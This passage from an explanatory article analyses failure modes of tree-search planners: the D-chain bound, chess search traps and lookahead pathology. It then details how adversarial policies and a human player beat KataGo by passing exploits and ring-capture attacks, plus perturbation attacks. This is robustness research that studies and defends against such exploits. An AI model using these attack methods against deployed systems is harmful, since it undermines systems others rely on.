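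A small extension of the construction, found in neither paper, makes the error large. It multiplies every exit prize by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1 and leaves the final prize at 1. Neighbouring exits then differ by $s/D$ instead of $1/D$, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged, so $cD/s$ replaces $cD$ in the bound. Halving the exit prizes gives $2cD$. At $D=20$ with $c=2$, the bound is $2^{64}$ simulations, which would take almost 600 years at a billion a second. The best exit prize is 0.475, so the planner loses about half of the available reward.

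| Depth | Exit prizes | Leaves in the full tree | Simulations needed with PUCT, at least | Loss from the first exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | original | 65,536 | $2^{32}$ | 0.06 |
| 20 | original | about 1 million | $2^{256}$ | 0.05 |
| 20 | halved | about 1 million | $2^{64}$ | 0.53 |
| 30 | divided by ten | about 1 billion | $2^{1024}$ | 0.90 |

When the exit prizes are smaller, the chain must be longer to defeat the search, because the search favors each exit over the next less strongly. At $D=16$, halving the prizes reduces the bound to 256 simulations, which a planner can easily run. But the required length grows slowly as the prizes shrink. In the 30-step chain, the planner misses nine tenths of the reward, and the tree is still small enough for a computer to enumerate in seconds.

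### Which searches escape

The bound rests on several assumptions, and some changes to the algorithm defeat it completely.

The analysis assumes that the search keeps revisiting exits after observing their rewards, which is pointless in a deterministic environment. A search that closes off each finished line after one visit would need about two simulations per step, or a few dozen for a 16-step chain. Orseau and Munos acknowledge this workaround and suggest removing the terminal states, so that each exit opens onto an endless tree. The search then has a reason to keep returning to the exits, since a better reward might lie deeper.

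The derivation also assumes that the networks give the search no help. A value network that rated the chain highly would raise $Q_d$ above the next exit's prize, and the inequality would fail. If a policy network gave continuing a probability of 0.9, the counts near the end would have to grow by only about a ninth per step instead of doubling, so the chain would have to be much longer before the squaring began. A policy network that favoured leaving would make the problem worse, because the $c$ in the recursion is the PUCT constant times the probability of continuing, so a tenfold lower probability requires a hundredfold more visits at each step.

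Backing up the maximum value instead of the average does not by itself help on the D-chain. The derivation uses only the fact that nothing found beyond a node is better than the next exit, which is true of the best result as well as the average. The search fails because of the rule it uses to allocate simulations.

Coquelin and Munos trace the failure to UCT's confidence term, the bonus added to a node's average reward. In the slot-machine problem, a machine's average payout plus the bonus is very probably at least the machine's true value. In a tree, however, the rewards at a node depend on what the search has chosen below it. If the search has explored only bad continuations, the average plus the bonus can be far below the value of the best one.

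According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the original convergence proof had a related flaw: it relied on independence assumptions that do not hold in a search tree. Later proofs use exploration bonuses that grow as a power of the number of visits. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) proves convergence for such a search when transitions are random and the horizon is fixed. A user who can estimate the smallest gap in value between actions can calculate suitable exploration constants and a number of simulations that makes a near-optimal answer likely. In an unfamiliar environment, that gap is usually unknown, and the number of simulations may be enormous.

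Other methods have better worst-case bounds, at a price. Coquelin and Munos propose three of them:

- Modified UCT multiplies the bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the remaining depth, so that it really is an upper bound on the node's value. The total reward lost over $n$ simulations is then at most about $(1+\sqrt2)^D\sqrt n$, leaving out logarithmic factors. This is one exponential instead of two, but at $D=16$ the full bound becomes informative only after roughly $10^{15}$ simulations.
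- Flat UCB applies the slot-machine rule to the leaves and gives each inner node the largest upper bound among its children. The total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the search runs, but the limit is proportional to $2^D$.
- The Bandit Algorithm for Smooth Trees (BAST) assumes that the leaves below a node have similar values, and that they become more similar further down. It can then discard a bad branch after a few samples. If the differences shrink exponentially with depth, then for a given number of near-optimal leaves the bound on its loss grows only about in proportion to $D$, not to $2^D$.

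In an experiment with noisy observations of a smooth function, BAST lost less than Flat UCB over a million simulations, even when its estimate of the smoothness was poor. But the D-chain is not smooth in this sense. Every stretch of it contains both the final reward of 1 and the last exit, worth 0, so a correct smoothness estimate does not let BAST discard anything early.

Optimistic planning for deterministic problems relies on discounting instead. *EGG-SR* (2025) restates a bound by Munos in which the loss after $n$ expansions shrinks as

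$$n^{-\log(1/\gamma)/\log\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the effective number of near-optimal branches at each node. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa=1.1$, making the loss ten times smaller takes about eight times as much search. With $\kappa=2$ it takes almost four million times as much. Without discounting the exponent is zero, and the bound promises no improvement.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024), which also uses the D-chain, describes MENTS, a search method that selects actions at random, with better-looking ones more likely. It backs up values by dynamic programming instead of the usual averaging. Random selection gives MENTS some chance of reaching the end of the chain in any simulation, whereas PUCT gets there only when its exploration bonuses lead it to continue along the chain at every step.

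Some tractable planners can therefore solve the D-chain. But the D-chain shows that neither UCT nor PUCT is guaranteed to come close to expectimax in every environment when it has a correct model, an uninformative network and a realistic budget.

### Traps in chess

The D-chain hides one good leaf among many bad ones. As Nguyen and Ramanujan point out, a two-player game cannot hide a win this way, because a winning strategy needs an answer to every reply and so leads to exponentially many winning leaves. But it can hide the refutation of a bad move.

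*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) calls such a position a search trap. A player is at risk if some available move would give the opponent a forced win, and the trap's level is the length of that win. A minimax search of depth $k+1$ would detect a level-$k$ trap. The paper considers levels up to 7, shallow enough for an opponent to find with modest computation.

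Chess has many of these traps. In a sample of 200 grandmaster games, roughly 12% of positions at 47 plies (a ply is one move by one player) contained a trap of level 5 or less. In games with some random moves, the figure was as high as 15%. The researchers argue that Go should have far fewer traps, since a game won by total territory rarely ends abruptly. But Go has dangerous positions too, such as the cyclic ones that later defeated superhuman programs.

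They then gave UCT as many nodes as minimax needed to detect the trap, and compared the values it assigned to the losing move and to its top-ranked move. The true value of the losing move is $-1$.

| Level of trap | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the losing move below its top choice in all four positions, so the ranking alone would have avoided the trap each time. But at levels 5 and 7 the difference was only about 0.01. Four positions are a small sample, but they show that UCT can rate a certain loss almost as highly as its top choice.

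To test whether UCT had visited the losing move too rarely, the researchers started the search inside the trap. UCT's estimate of the value of a level-3 trap quickly fell to $-1$. For levels 5 and 7, the estimate generally stayed above $-0.15$, even with ten times as many nodes as minimax needed, although UCT found some of the level-7 wins after about five times minimax's effort. UCT struggled with these deeper traps because it spent most of its time on positions beyond the end of the winning line, nearly 70% in the level-5 trap and nearly 95% in the level-7 trap.

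A better evaluator did not fix this. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman replaced UCT's random playouts with GNU Chess's evaluation function. With 1,000 iterations, the new version scored 96.5% against ordinary UCT with 10,000 iterations. But even with 50,000 iterations, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same evaluation function. The paper concludes that the structure of chess matters at least as much as the quality of the evaluator.

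They also looked for soft traps, in which a wrong move loses the player a significant advantage rather than the game. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, an eight-ply and a two-ply search gave significantly different values for the best move in at least one position.

Experiments on artificial trees show how much misleading early samples can slow UCT. In trees 20 plies deep, the searching player could force a win only in the left half, but the leaves in the right half looked better on average. When the win was shallow and the refutation on the right was deep, UCT took about 560 iterations to settle on the win if its first samples favoured the left, and 3,800 if they favoured the right. Even after UCT found the refutation, favourable results from the right half stayed in the root's average, and only a long run of wins on the left could outweigh them.

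Programmers have ways to handle many of these traps. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (Lanctot, Winands and colleagues, 2014) describes MCTS-Solver, which backs up proven wins and losses separately from the averages, with negligible overhead. Once the search has proved that a move loses, it stops visiting that move, however many good results the move had earlier.

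Better playouts help too. The same researchers tested this in Breakthrough, a game in which each side races to get one piece across a chessboard, and which has a reputation for traps. Their improved playouts always took an immediate win, blocked an immediate loss and favoured capturing undefended pieces. A program with these playouts won 94.3% of its games against one with random playouts.

They then gave each node a second value, computed by minimax from a heuristic evaluation, and had the search select moves using a weighted average of this value and the usual mean. With a weight of 0.4 on the minimax value, the program won 82.3% of 1,000 games against the same program without it. Both sides already used MCTS-Solver, so the solver had left much room for improvement in this game. A solver can back up a forced win only after the search finds it, and UCT's tendency to search too deep can delay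 that.

The contrast between the two kinds of search is sharper in some games than in others. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* reports that both UCT and minimax play Mancala well with little enhancement. Lanctot and colleagues still found that adding minimax values also helped in Kalah, a member of the Mancala family.

AlphaZero's success in chess shows that strong networks can compensate for much of the weakness, though probably not all of it. *Similarity Measures based on Local Game Trees* (Evans and Turrini, 2019) still names trap states as a key problem for MCTS in games like chess. Its example is a position from the sixth game of the 2018 world championship match, where AlphaZero missed a forced 30-move mate that Stockfish found on a supercomputer. This single position is evidence that a strong MCTS engine can miss long forcing sequences, but the line is much longer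 than a level-7 trap, so it doesn't show that such an engine overlooks shallow traps.

### When more search makes the decision worse

A search trap may take too long to find, and in some games additional search even makes decisions worse. Researchers discovered this effect, called lookahead pathology, in minimax in the 1980s, and Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether it also occurs in UCT.

Critical win-loss games are a family of artificial games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. If the player to move has already lost, every move leads to another lost position. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability $q$, the critical rate. A winning player cannot make a mistake at $q=0$ and always has exactly one correct move at $q=1$. The program generates positions only when the search reaches them,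 so the games can be arbitrarily deep, and the true value of every position is known without any search.

The games become difficult because winning and losing subtrees soon look alike. Suppose each position has $b$ moves. If the player to move is winning, the average share of moves that keep the win is

$$k=1-q\left(1-\frac1b\right).$$

Let $f$ be the share of positions in one layer of a subtree that are wins for the searching player. When the searching player moves, a fraction $k$ of the children of won positions are also won and all children of lost positions are also lost, so the share in the next layer is $kf$. When the opponent moves, the same applies to the opponent's wins, so the share in the next layer is $1-k(1-f)$. In both cases the difference between two subtrees' shares, $f_1-f_2$, becomes $k(f_1-f_2)$.

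At the root, the difference between a winning and a losing move is 1. With two moves per position and $q=1$, $k$ is one half, so the difference halves with every ply. Four plies further down, the searching player is winning in 37.5% of the positions below the good move and 31.25% of those below the bad one. After ten plies the difference is 1/1024. (The closed formula printed in the paper has a wrong exponent in one term and gives a share above 1 at the root, but the recurrence is correct.)

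Minimax can still tell the subtrees apart if its evaluations are correct, because it tracks which side can force the result. An average over the subtree loses that information. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove a theorem about this for $q=1$. With a budget of $N$ nodes, UCT shows lookahead pathology if its exploration constant is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}},$$

even if the evaluator gives the exact value of every position. An exact evaluator would reveal the right move after a single ply, so in this case the extra search spoils a decision that was already correct.

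The theorem uses a very large constant, about 8,500 for 1,000 nodes and about 6.6 million for 100,000 nodes, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 for chess. With a constant that large, the values no longer influence selection, and UCT visits all positions layer by layer. The theorem is therefore about averaging over a breadth-first tree, under settings no sensible user would choose.

Even then the two averages never become exactly equal. With two moves per position and ten complete layers below each of the root's children, each subtree has 2,047 positions, and the good one has 11 more winning positions than the bad one. But a search usually stops partway through a layer, and which positions it has reached in that layer is random. As the layers get larger, this random variation can easily outweigh the small lead. An imperfect evaluator adds more noise.

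The experiments matter more than the theorem because they show pathology with much smaller exploration constants. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. The main games were 50 plies deep. For the evaluator, they drew scores at random from Stockfish's score distributions for winning and losing chess positions. They then divided the share of correct decisions at each budget by the share at 10 iterations, so a ratio below 1 meant that the extra search had made decisions less accurate.

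At a critical rate of 1, UCT showed pathology with every exploration constant, branching factor and evaluator in the main experiment. The pathology persisted in games 200 and 2,000 plies deep, and with evaluators modelled on Othello. At a rate of 0.9 it appeared mainly when positions had many moves and UCT explored heavily, and at 0.5 it was almost absent. In a separate test with exact position values, it appeared only in the high-exploration settings, in line with the theorem.

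How far this applies to real games depends on how often they resemble the unforgiving ones. The researchers estimated critical rates in chess by comparing deep Stockfish searches of a position and of all its successors. In about 40 to 50% of the sampled positions, the rate was above 0.9. This estimate probably exaggerates how unforgiving chess is, because the method ignores draws. A move that takes Stockfish's score from slightly positive to slightly negative counts as turning a win into a loss.

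The artificial evaluator is also unrealistic in that its errors are independent from one position to the next, and it is no more accurate deep in the tree than near the root. In many real games, positions close to the end are easier to judge, which gives deeper search an advantage it lacks in these games. The researchers say it remains to be seen whether the effect occurs in real applications, and they recommend plotting decision quality against search effort before relying on UCT.

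Averaging cannot be the only cause, since minimax with alpha-beta pruning also showed pathology in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above. This fits Nau and colleagues' earlier finding that minimax is most vulnerable when positions have many moves and neighbouring positions have unrelated values. However, UCT showed little or no pathology in P-games, the artificial games in which researchers first discovered the effect in minimax. In a P-game, the values of the final positions are independent of each other, and the program has to keep the whole tree in memory. The tests therefore used at most 20 plies with two moves per position, and larger P-games might behave differently.

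Heavier exploration, the obvious remedy for the D-chain, made pathology more likely in critical win-loss games with a critical rate of 0.9. It also helps little on the D-chain itself, because a modest increase in the chain's length offsets a large increase in the exploration constant. If the planner raises its constant from $c=2$ to $c=20$, lengthening the chain from 16 steps to 24 restores the bound of $2^{32}$ simulations.

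## How did a weak player come to beat superhuman Go programs?

An opponent, unlike a fixed environment such as the D-chain, can study a planner and set traps for it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a program that beat KataGo in almost every game, even though a human novice could beat that program.

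KataGo follows AlphaZero's design. Without search, it plays directly from the policy network and is about as strong as a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they estimate its rating is more than 600 points above the best human player's, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

### What the attacker could do

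During a game the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Outside the games it could give KataGo's network any position and read the output, but it could not see the network's weights. The researchers call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a released program has at least this much. KataGo was frozen, so it could not learn from its losses.

A high win rate alone would not prove that the adversary had found a flaw, because a better Go program would also beat KataGo. The researchers therefore also measured how much computation the adversary used and looked for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and the third player beats the adversary. They knew that KataGo must have weaknesses, since nobody can compute perfect play in Go. But they expected those weaknesses to be hard to find, because self-play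 tends to find and remove the easy ones.

### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned from self-play. Wang and colleagues trained their program with a method they call victim-play, in which it played against a fixed copy of KataGo. They trained it only on its own turns because they wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary's search also had to change. Predicting the opponent's moves with the player's own network, as AlphaZero does, would mislead the adversary here. Adversarial MCTS uses a different rule for each side:

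$$\text{next move at } s=\begin{cases}\arg\max_a \text{PUCT}(a) & \text{if the adversary is to move,}\\[2pt] \text{a sample from } \pi_v(\cdot\mid s) & \text{if the victim is to move,}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi_v$ is the victim's policy network. When the search averages its evaluations, it leaves out unfinished positions where the victim is to move.

For example, suppose the victim has two replies to a move, one losing and one winning, and its network gives the winning reply a probability of 5%. Minimax values the move at $-1$ for the adversary. Adversarial MCTS values it at about $0.95-0.05=0.9$ and will play it. The adversary's search thus approximates expectimax against one particular opponent, while KataGo's search approximates minimax.

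This sampling version, A-MCTS-S, accurately models a victim that does not search, but it underestimates one that does. The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, runs the victim's whole search whenever the victim is to move. It predicts the victim much better but multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's search budget, so the researchers trained the adversary with A-MCTS-S.

The adversary sometimes lost because it used the model that took less compute. A Go expert on the team examined ten losses and found that in four of them the adversary could have captured a decisive group immediately or on its next turn, but let the group escape. In some of these cases its search had predicted that the victim would not defend, so the capture did not seem urgent. The recursive version found the right move in those positions.

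The adversary started from random weights, and its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. At first it would have lost almost every game against the finished KataGo, so it trained on a curriculum. It played early versions of KataGo first and moved on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold, initially 50% and later 75%. It also used KataGo's training method, which has the network predict details such as who will own each point on the board, so it could learn something even from lost games.

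Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind tried a similar attack on Leduc poker, also with a curriculum over the victim's search budget. The attack generalised a poker technique that relied on a shallow search and a simple hand-written evaluation. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of games against an AlphaZero agent without search and 65% against the same agent with 800 visits.

That agent was a private replica of AlphaZero that had never played a human or KataGo. Comparisons through other programs suggest that at 800 visits its strength was somewhere between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman. So the result left some doubt about whether such attacks would work on a clearly superhuman program.

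### Winning by passing

A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then usually agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not avoid capture, and remove them before counting the score. Computer programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board automatically. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. KataGo's version first removes stones inside a completely secure enemy area but leaves other dead stones on the board.

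The first adversary took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. A human would consider most of those stones dead and KataGo far ahead. KataGo passed, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Because the scattered stones were still on the board, KataGo got no points for the territory around them, while the adversary kept the points for its corner.

This pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the other three by not passing. After KataGo's last move, its value network always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. The network also predicted that KataGo would win by about 135 points on average, when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller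 network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right, so these positions are not inherently too hard for a neural network to judge.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected to the scoring because people normally remove dead stones before applying the Tromp-Taylor rules, and KataGo would have won if that had been done. Wang and colleagues reply that they had configured KataGo for exactly these rules, that no other set of rules was more common in its training, and that they had switched off all its features for more human-like play. The objection is a good reason not to conclude much from the result about how well KataGo understands Go. But the rules define the game the planner is solving, and an exact planner would not have passed when passing lost the game.

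The researchers stopped the attack by prohibiting KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside its own pass-alive territory, an area it would keep even if it passed for the rest of the game. With this rule, KataGo beat the pass-adversary in all 1,000 test games. The rule hardly weakened KataGo, which won 456 of 1,000 games against the unmodified version when neither side searched.

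The rule also created a new weakness. In some positions, known as seki, whoever plays first in a shared area loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. The defended KataGo often could not pass and had to play the losing move. Another adversary, trained separately, learned to set up such positions. It beat the defended program but lost to the original.

A small amount of search by KataGo also mostly stops the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the pass-adversary won 15% of its games with the sampling search and 88% with the recursive search. At 16 visits, it won only 8% even with the recursive search, probably because the loss is only two passes away and a short search can reach the true score.

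### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack against the defended KataGo. The new curriculum had 28 stages, starting with a very early version of KataGo, working up to the strongest one, and then raising that version's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The cyclic adversary used 14% of KataGo's training compute but less than 2% as many games, because each game against a victim that searches deeply takes a lot of compute. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

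| KataGo's setting | Games | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defended, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Undefended, no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Defended, 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |

The adversary also beat the undefended program, so it was not just exploiting the ban on passing. It still won most games when KataGo had far more search. If each side plays Black and White equally often, the value of the game is 0, so a win rate of 97.3% means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

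The adversary wins these games by capturing stones. In Go, adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A group with two separate empty points inside it is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both but cannot play on either one while the other is open.

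Suppose the adversary plays White. It first places a small group of stones in an area where Black is strong. The group looks dead, and Black surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. White then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, reducing its liberties. If Black does nothing, White fills the last of them and captures the ring. Black can escape easily until late in this process, for example by connecting the ring to another black group or by capturing some of the stones around it.

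In one game that the team's expert analysed, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, playing White, opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 White began the small group that would sit inside the ring, and at move 74 it began to surround the ring, which took more than 100 moves. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved its stones and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that someone who had played for a few months might find the saving move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after White's move 189 it could no longer save the ring.

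The adversary took a long time to find this strategy. Early in training, it beat weak versions of KataGo without any pattern the expert could recognise. After about 220 million training steps, it was trapping large groups of any shape, with many stones around them left one move from capture. This worked against KataGo's strongest network without search, but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Ring captures became the adversary's main method at around 270 million steps, but did not work consistently against KataGo with search until near 500 million.

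The expert suspects that in the earlier traps, the capture came too soon after KataGo's mistake, so the search could find it in advance. The traps that worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits seemed to leave at least three moves between the last chance to escape and the capture.

### What failed inside KataGo

In a typical loss, KataGo's value estimate put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it swung wildly first. The adversary's estimate was less extreme and changed much more slowly. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that KataGo can still predict a win with high confidence many moves after its position has become hopeless.

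Averaging helps little if the value network makes the same mistake in every position with the threatened ring. The search can correct the estimate by following the line to the capture, but it is unlikely to make many visits there while the position looks won.

The policy network fails too, since KataGo lost every game to the cyclic adversary when it played without search. This is unsurprising, because the network learned to imitate a search that relied on the same mistaken values. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) reports flaws in AlphaZero's policy and value networks that its search hides. KataGo's search did not hide its flaw even with 4,096 visits.

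The ring itself seems to cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues took positions that contained a ring and broke it with a tiny change, such as swapping the colour of one stone. The changes didn't affect the best move or the safety of any group, so the network's evaluation should barely have changed. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

The researchers then compared the network's activations on such pairs of boards. A few channels at layer 26 differed strongly across the whole board, and earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out when they compared the attacked network with a later version that had trained on ring positions. Those channels did not differ unusually when the ring was already broken in both boards of a pair.

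This links the channels to rings but does not show that the channels cause the error. Other differences between the attacked network and the later version build up from around layer 11 and become pronounced between layers 16 and 22, so layer 26 may just pass on an earlier mistake. The researchers acknowledge this. They did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed, and they examined only a handful of positions.

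David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network may count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. On a ring, the information could keep circling and the network could count the same points repeatedly, so the group would appear to have many more liberties than it has. This would explain why the network rates the ring as so safe, but the activation study did not test this explanation.

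Whatever the mechanism, KataGo had little chance to learn how to handle rings, because they are very rare in normal play. The adversary built one in game after game, but it needed space to do so. On boards smaller than 12 by 12, it did not build rings and did not win.

### Two stones that should change nothing

Lan and colleagues attacked Go programs by editing positions from game records instead of playing against the programs. They added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually deep inside territory that a player already controlled, and checked whether the program's evaluation or chosen move became badly wrong.

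To do this automatically, the researchers needed a judge stronger than the program under attack, so they used KataGo with 800 simulations. An edit was valid if it changed the judge's win estimate by at most 0.1. An attack on the value estimate succeeded if the program's estimate was within 0.15 of the judge's on the original position but off by at least 0.5 on the edited one. An attack on the move succeeded if the program switched from a good move to one that lowered the judge's win estimate by at least 0.5. Because the judge might also be wrong about the edited position, the researchers made it consider the move that had been best before the edit.

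They tested KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table gives the share of games in which they found at least one successful edit.

| KataGo's simulations | Wrong value, one stone | Wrong value, two stones | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
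| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

(The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves at 50 simulations, but its table of results has 58% for wrong values and 68% for wrong moves.)

A success rate of 68% means that, for 68% of the games, KataGo misplayed at least one of the roughly 600,000 edited positions derived from that game. Three amateur players checked a random sample of 100 successful edits from all the experiments, which also covered other programs. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They recognised all the mistakes by networks without search as losing moves, but only 70% of the mistakes by programs with search, which were subtler.

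In one example, two meaningless stones made KataGo miss a move that would have captured a large white group. The policy network gave that move such a low probability that 50 simulations did not reveal its value. Many of the errors seem to come from the network's reliance on the last move. When the researchers averaged the network's output with its output for the same position reached by a different order of moves, the success rate of one-stone attacks on its choice of move, measured without search, fell from 84% to 58%.

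Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input along with the board, and in the edited history KataGo has just chosen to play a pointless stone. An attacker who could force KataGo to play particular moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found.

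The edited positions are still good evidence that the network's judgement is fragile. Wang and colleagues make a similar point with a board they built by hand. Black can always win from it by connecting its groups whenever White threatens to separate them, but when KataGo plays itself from this position, it loses 40% of the time as Black. Neither experiment shows that an opponent could bring about such a position, but the cyclic attack does, because KataGo chose all its own moves leading to the loss of the ring.

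### Why a novice can beat the adversary

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both adversaries. The pass-adversary lost overwhelmingly, and the cyclic adversary lost by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team let the public play the cyclic adversary on a Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the adversary's rank was around 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

In these games the adversary still used KataGo as its model of the opponent, which put it at a disadvantage. The researchers doubt that a model of human players would have helped much, since the adversary did not even transfer well to some other versions of KataGo.

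Training rewarded the adversary for whatever worked against KataGo, including moves that any other player would punish. Most players instead improve at Go by finding moves that work against good replies. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits per move did not improve its results and may have made them worse.

A weak version of KataGo was sometimes harder to exploit than a strong one. As the adversary learned to trap large groups, its results improved against the strongest network but got worse against a very early one. According to the expert, the early version, like human beginners, makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, and some of them happen to save the group. The stronger network defends only where it detects a threat.

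KataGo's losses to the adversary show that a program can beat strong players and still be vulnerable to a weak one, which counts against the common hope that self-play produces robust programs. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so a program that beats all the strong players should rarely lose to weak ones. Ratings based on ordinary matches would place the adversary far below KataGo and imply that the adversary would almost never win.

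### Other programs, and a human attacker

The cyclic adversary also won some games against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, though with so few wins, the difference could easily be chance. The adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it kept mispredicting what these opponents would play. Its win rates were low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

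Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the same server, a KataGo bot with no connection to the researchers. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A professional given that handicap would be almost certain to beat any human or machine. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

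Pelrine could combine the trap with sound play elsewhere and adapt when an opponent played unexpectedly, which probably explains why he succeeded so much more often than the adversary. He built an inner group, drew the program into surrounding it, closed an outer circle around the program's stones, and secured the capture before the program reacted. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Other players have since used ring attacks against several top programs, including FineArt and Sai.

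These wins show that the weakness is not specific to one network's weights, and that keeping a program private offers limited protection. Pelrine didn't need the weights or outputs of the programs he beat, and an attacker could develop a strategy on an open program and then use it against a closed one.

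## Do more search, adversarial training or a different network remove the weakness?

Exact search would not lose a ring of stones, because it would follow every line to the end of the game, find the capture, and play a saving move while one still existed. More search should therefore help KataGo, and it does, but the improvement is slow relative to the amount of search added.

The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against the undefended KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. When Wang and colleagues gave the same version more search, the adversary won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. About 2,400 times as much search therefore raised KataGo's share of wins from about 3% to 28%. With only 50 games, the adversary's true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, so the drop from 82% to 72% may be due to chance,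 but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be.

### Why extra visits do so little

If the value network misjudges every position in which the ring is still on the board, the moves around the ring all look about equally good. The values then hardly affect which moves PUCT selects, and each move gets a share of the visits close to its policy probability. Out of $N$ visits, a line of $k$ moves with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$ gets about

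$$N\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k.$$

Suppose White needs three more moves to capture the ring after the move KataGo intends to play. The policy network gives each of them a probability of 2%, and gives each of KataGo's two replies in between a probability of 50%. The whole sequence then has a probability of 0.000002, so about one visit in 500,000 reaches the capture. A search with 4,096 visits will almost certainly miss it, and a search with ten million will at first reach it only at that rate.

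The intended move keeps its high value until the search has refuted most of the plausible replies. When the search finds a capture, it lowers the value of the reply that allowed the capture and switches to another reply, which the value network still rates as winning. The search then has to follow that reply to a capture as well.

The win rates and KataGo's overconfident estimates were measured. This account of where the visits go is inferred from the selection rule, and the probabilities in the example are invented.

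Tamassia and Böhmer did count visits, in their much simpler mazes. In the hardest tests, they moved each hole to the other end of its wall, so the agent had to go right where it used to go left. Standard AlphaZero search did badly in these mazes, and a larger search budget hardly helped. Bumping into the wall where a hole used to be carries no penalty beyond the discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a simulated path has to include 14 bumps before its value falls by half.

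They solved the swapped mazes, even with small budgets, by changing how the search spends its visits:

- It sets the exploration constant to zero, so that it follows its best estimate deep enough to discover that the estimate is wrong.
- It keeps the relevant part of the tree after each real move instead of starting again.
- It cuts off any simulated path that returns to a state it has already visited.

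Blocking loops, the last change, mattered most. Without it, performance fell to almost zero at every search budget tested. Even a 512-node search kept planning towards the old hole and never explored past the wall. With loops blocked, the same search reached the goal several times and made most of its visits there.

These results show that when a planner's evaluator is wrong, allocating its visits better may help more than adding visits. But blocking loops would do little for KataGo, because the rules of Go already forbid repeating a board position. The mazes are also tiny and contain no opponent who could adapt to the new search.

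### Three ways to defend the network

A defender can also try to correct the network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences: training on hand-made ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. They then used Wang and colleagues' method to train new adversaries against each defended program.

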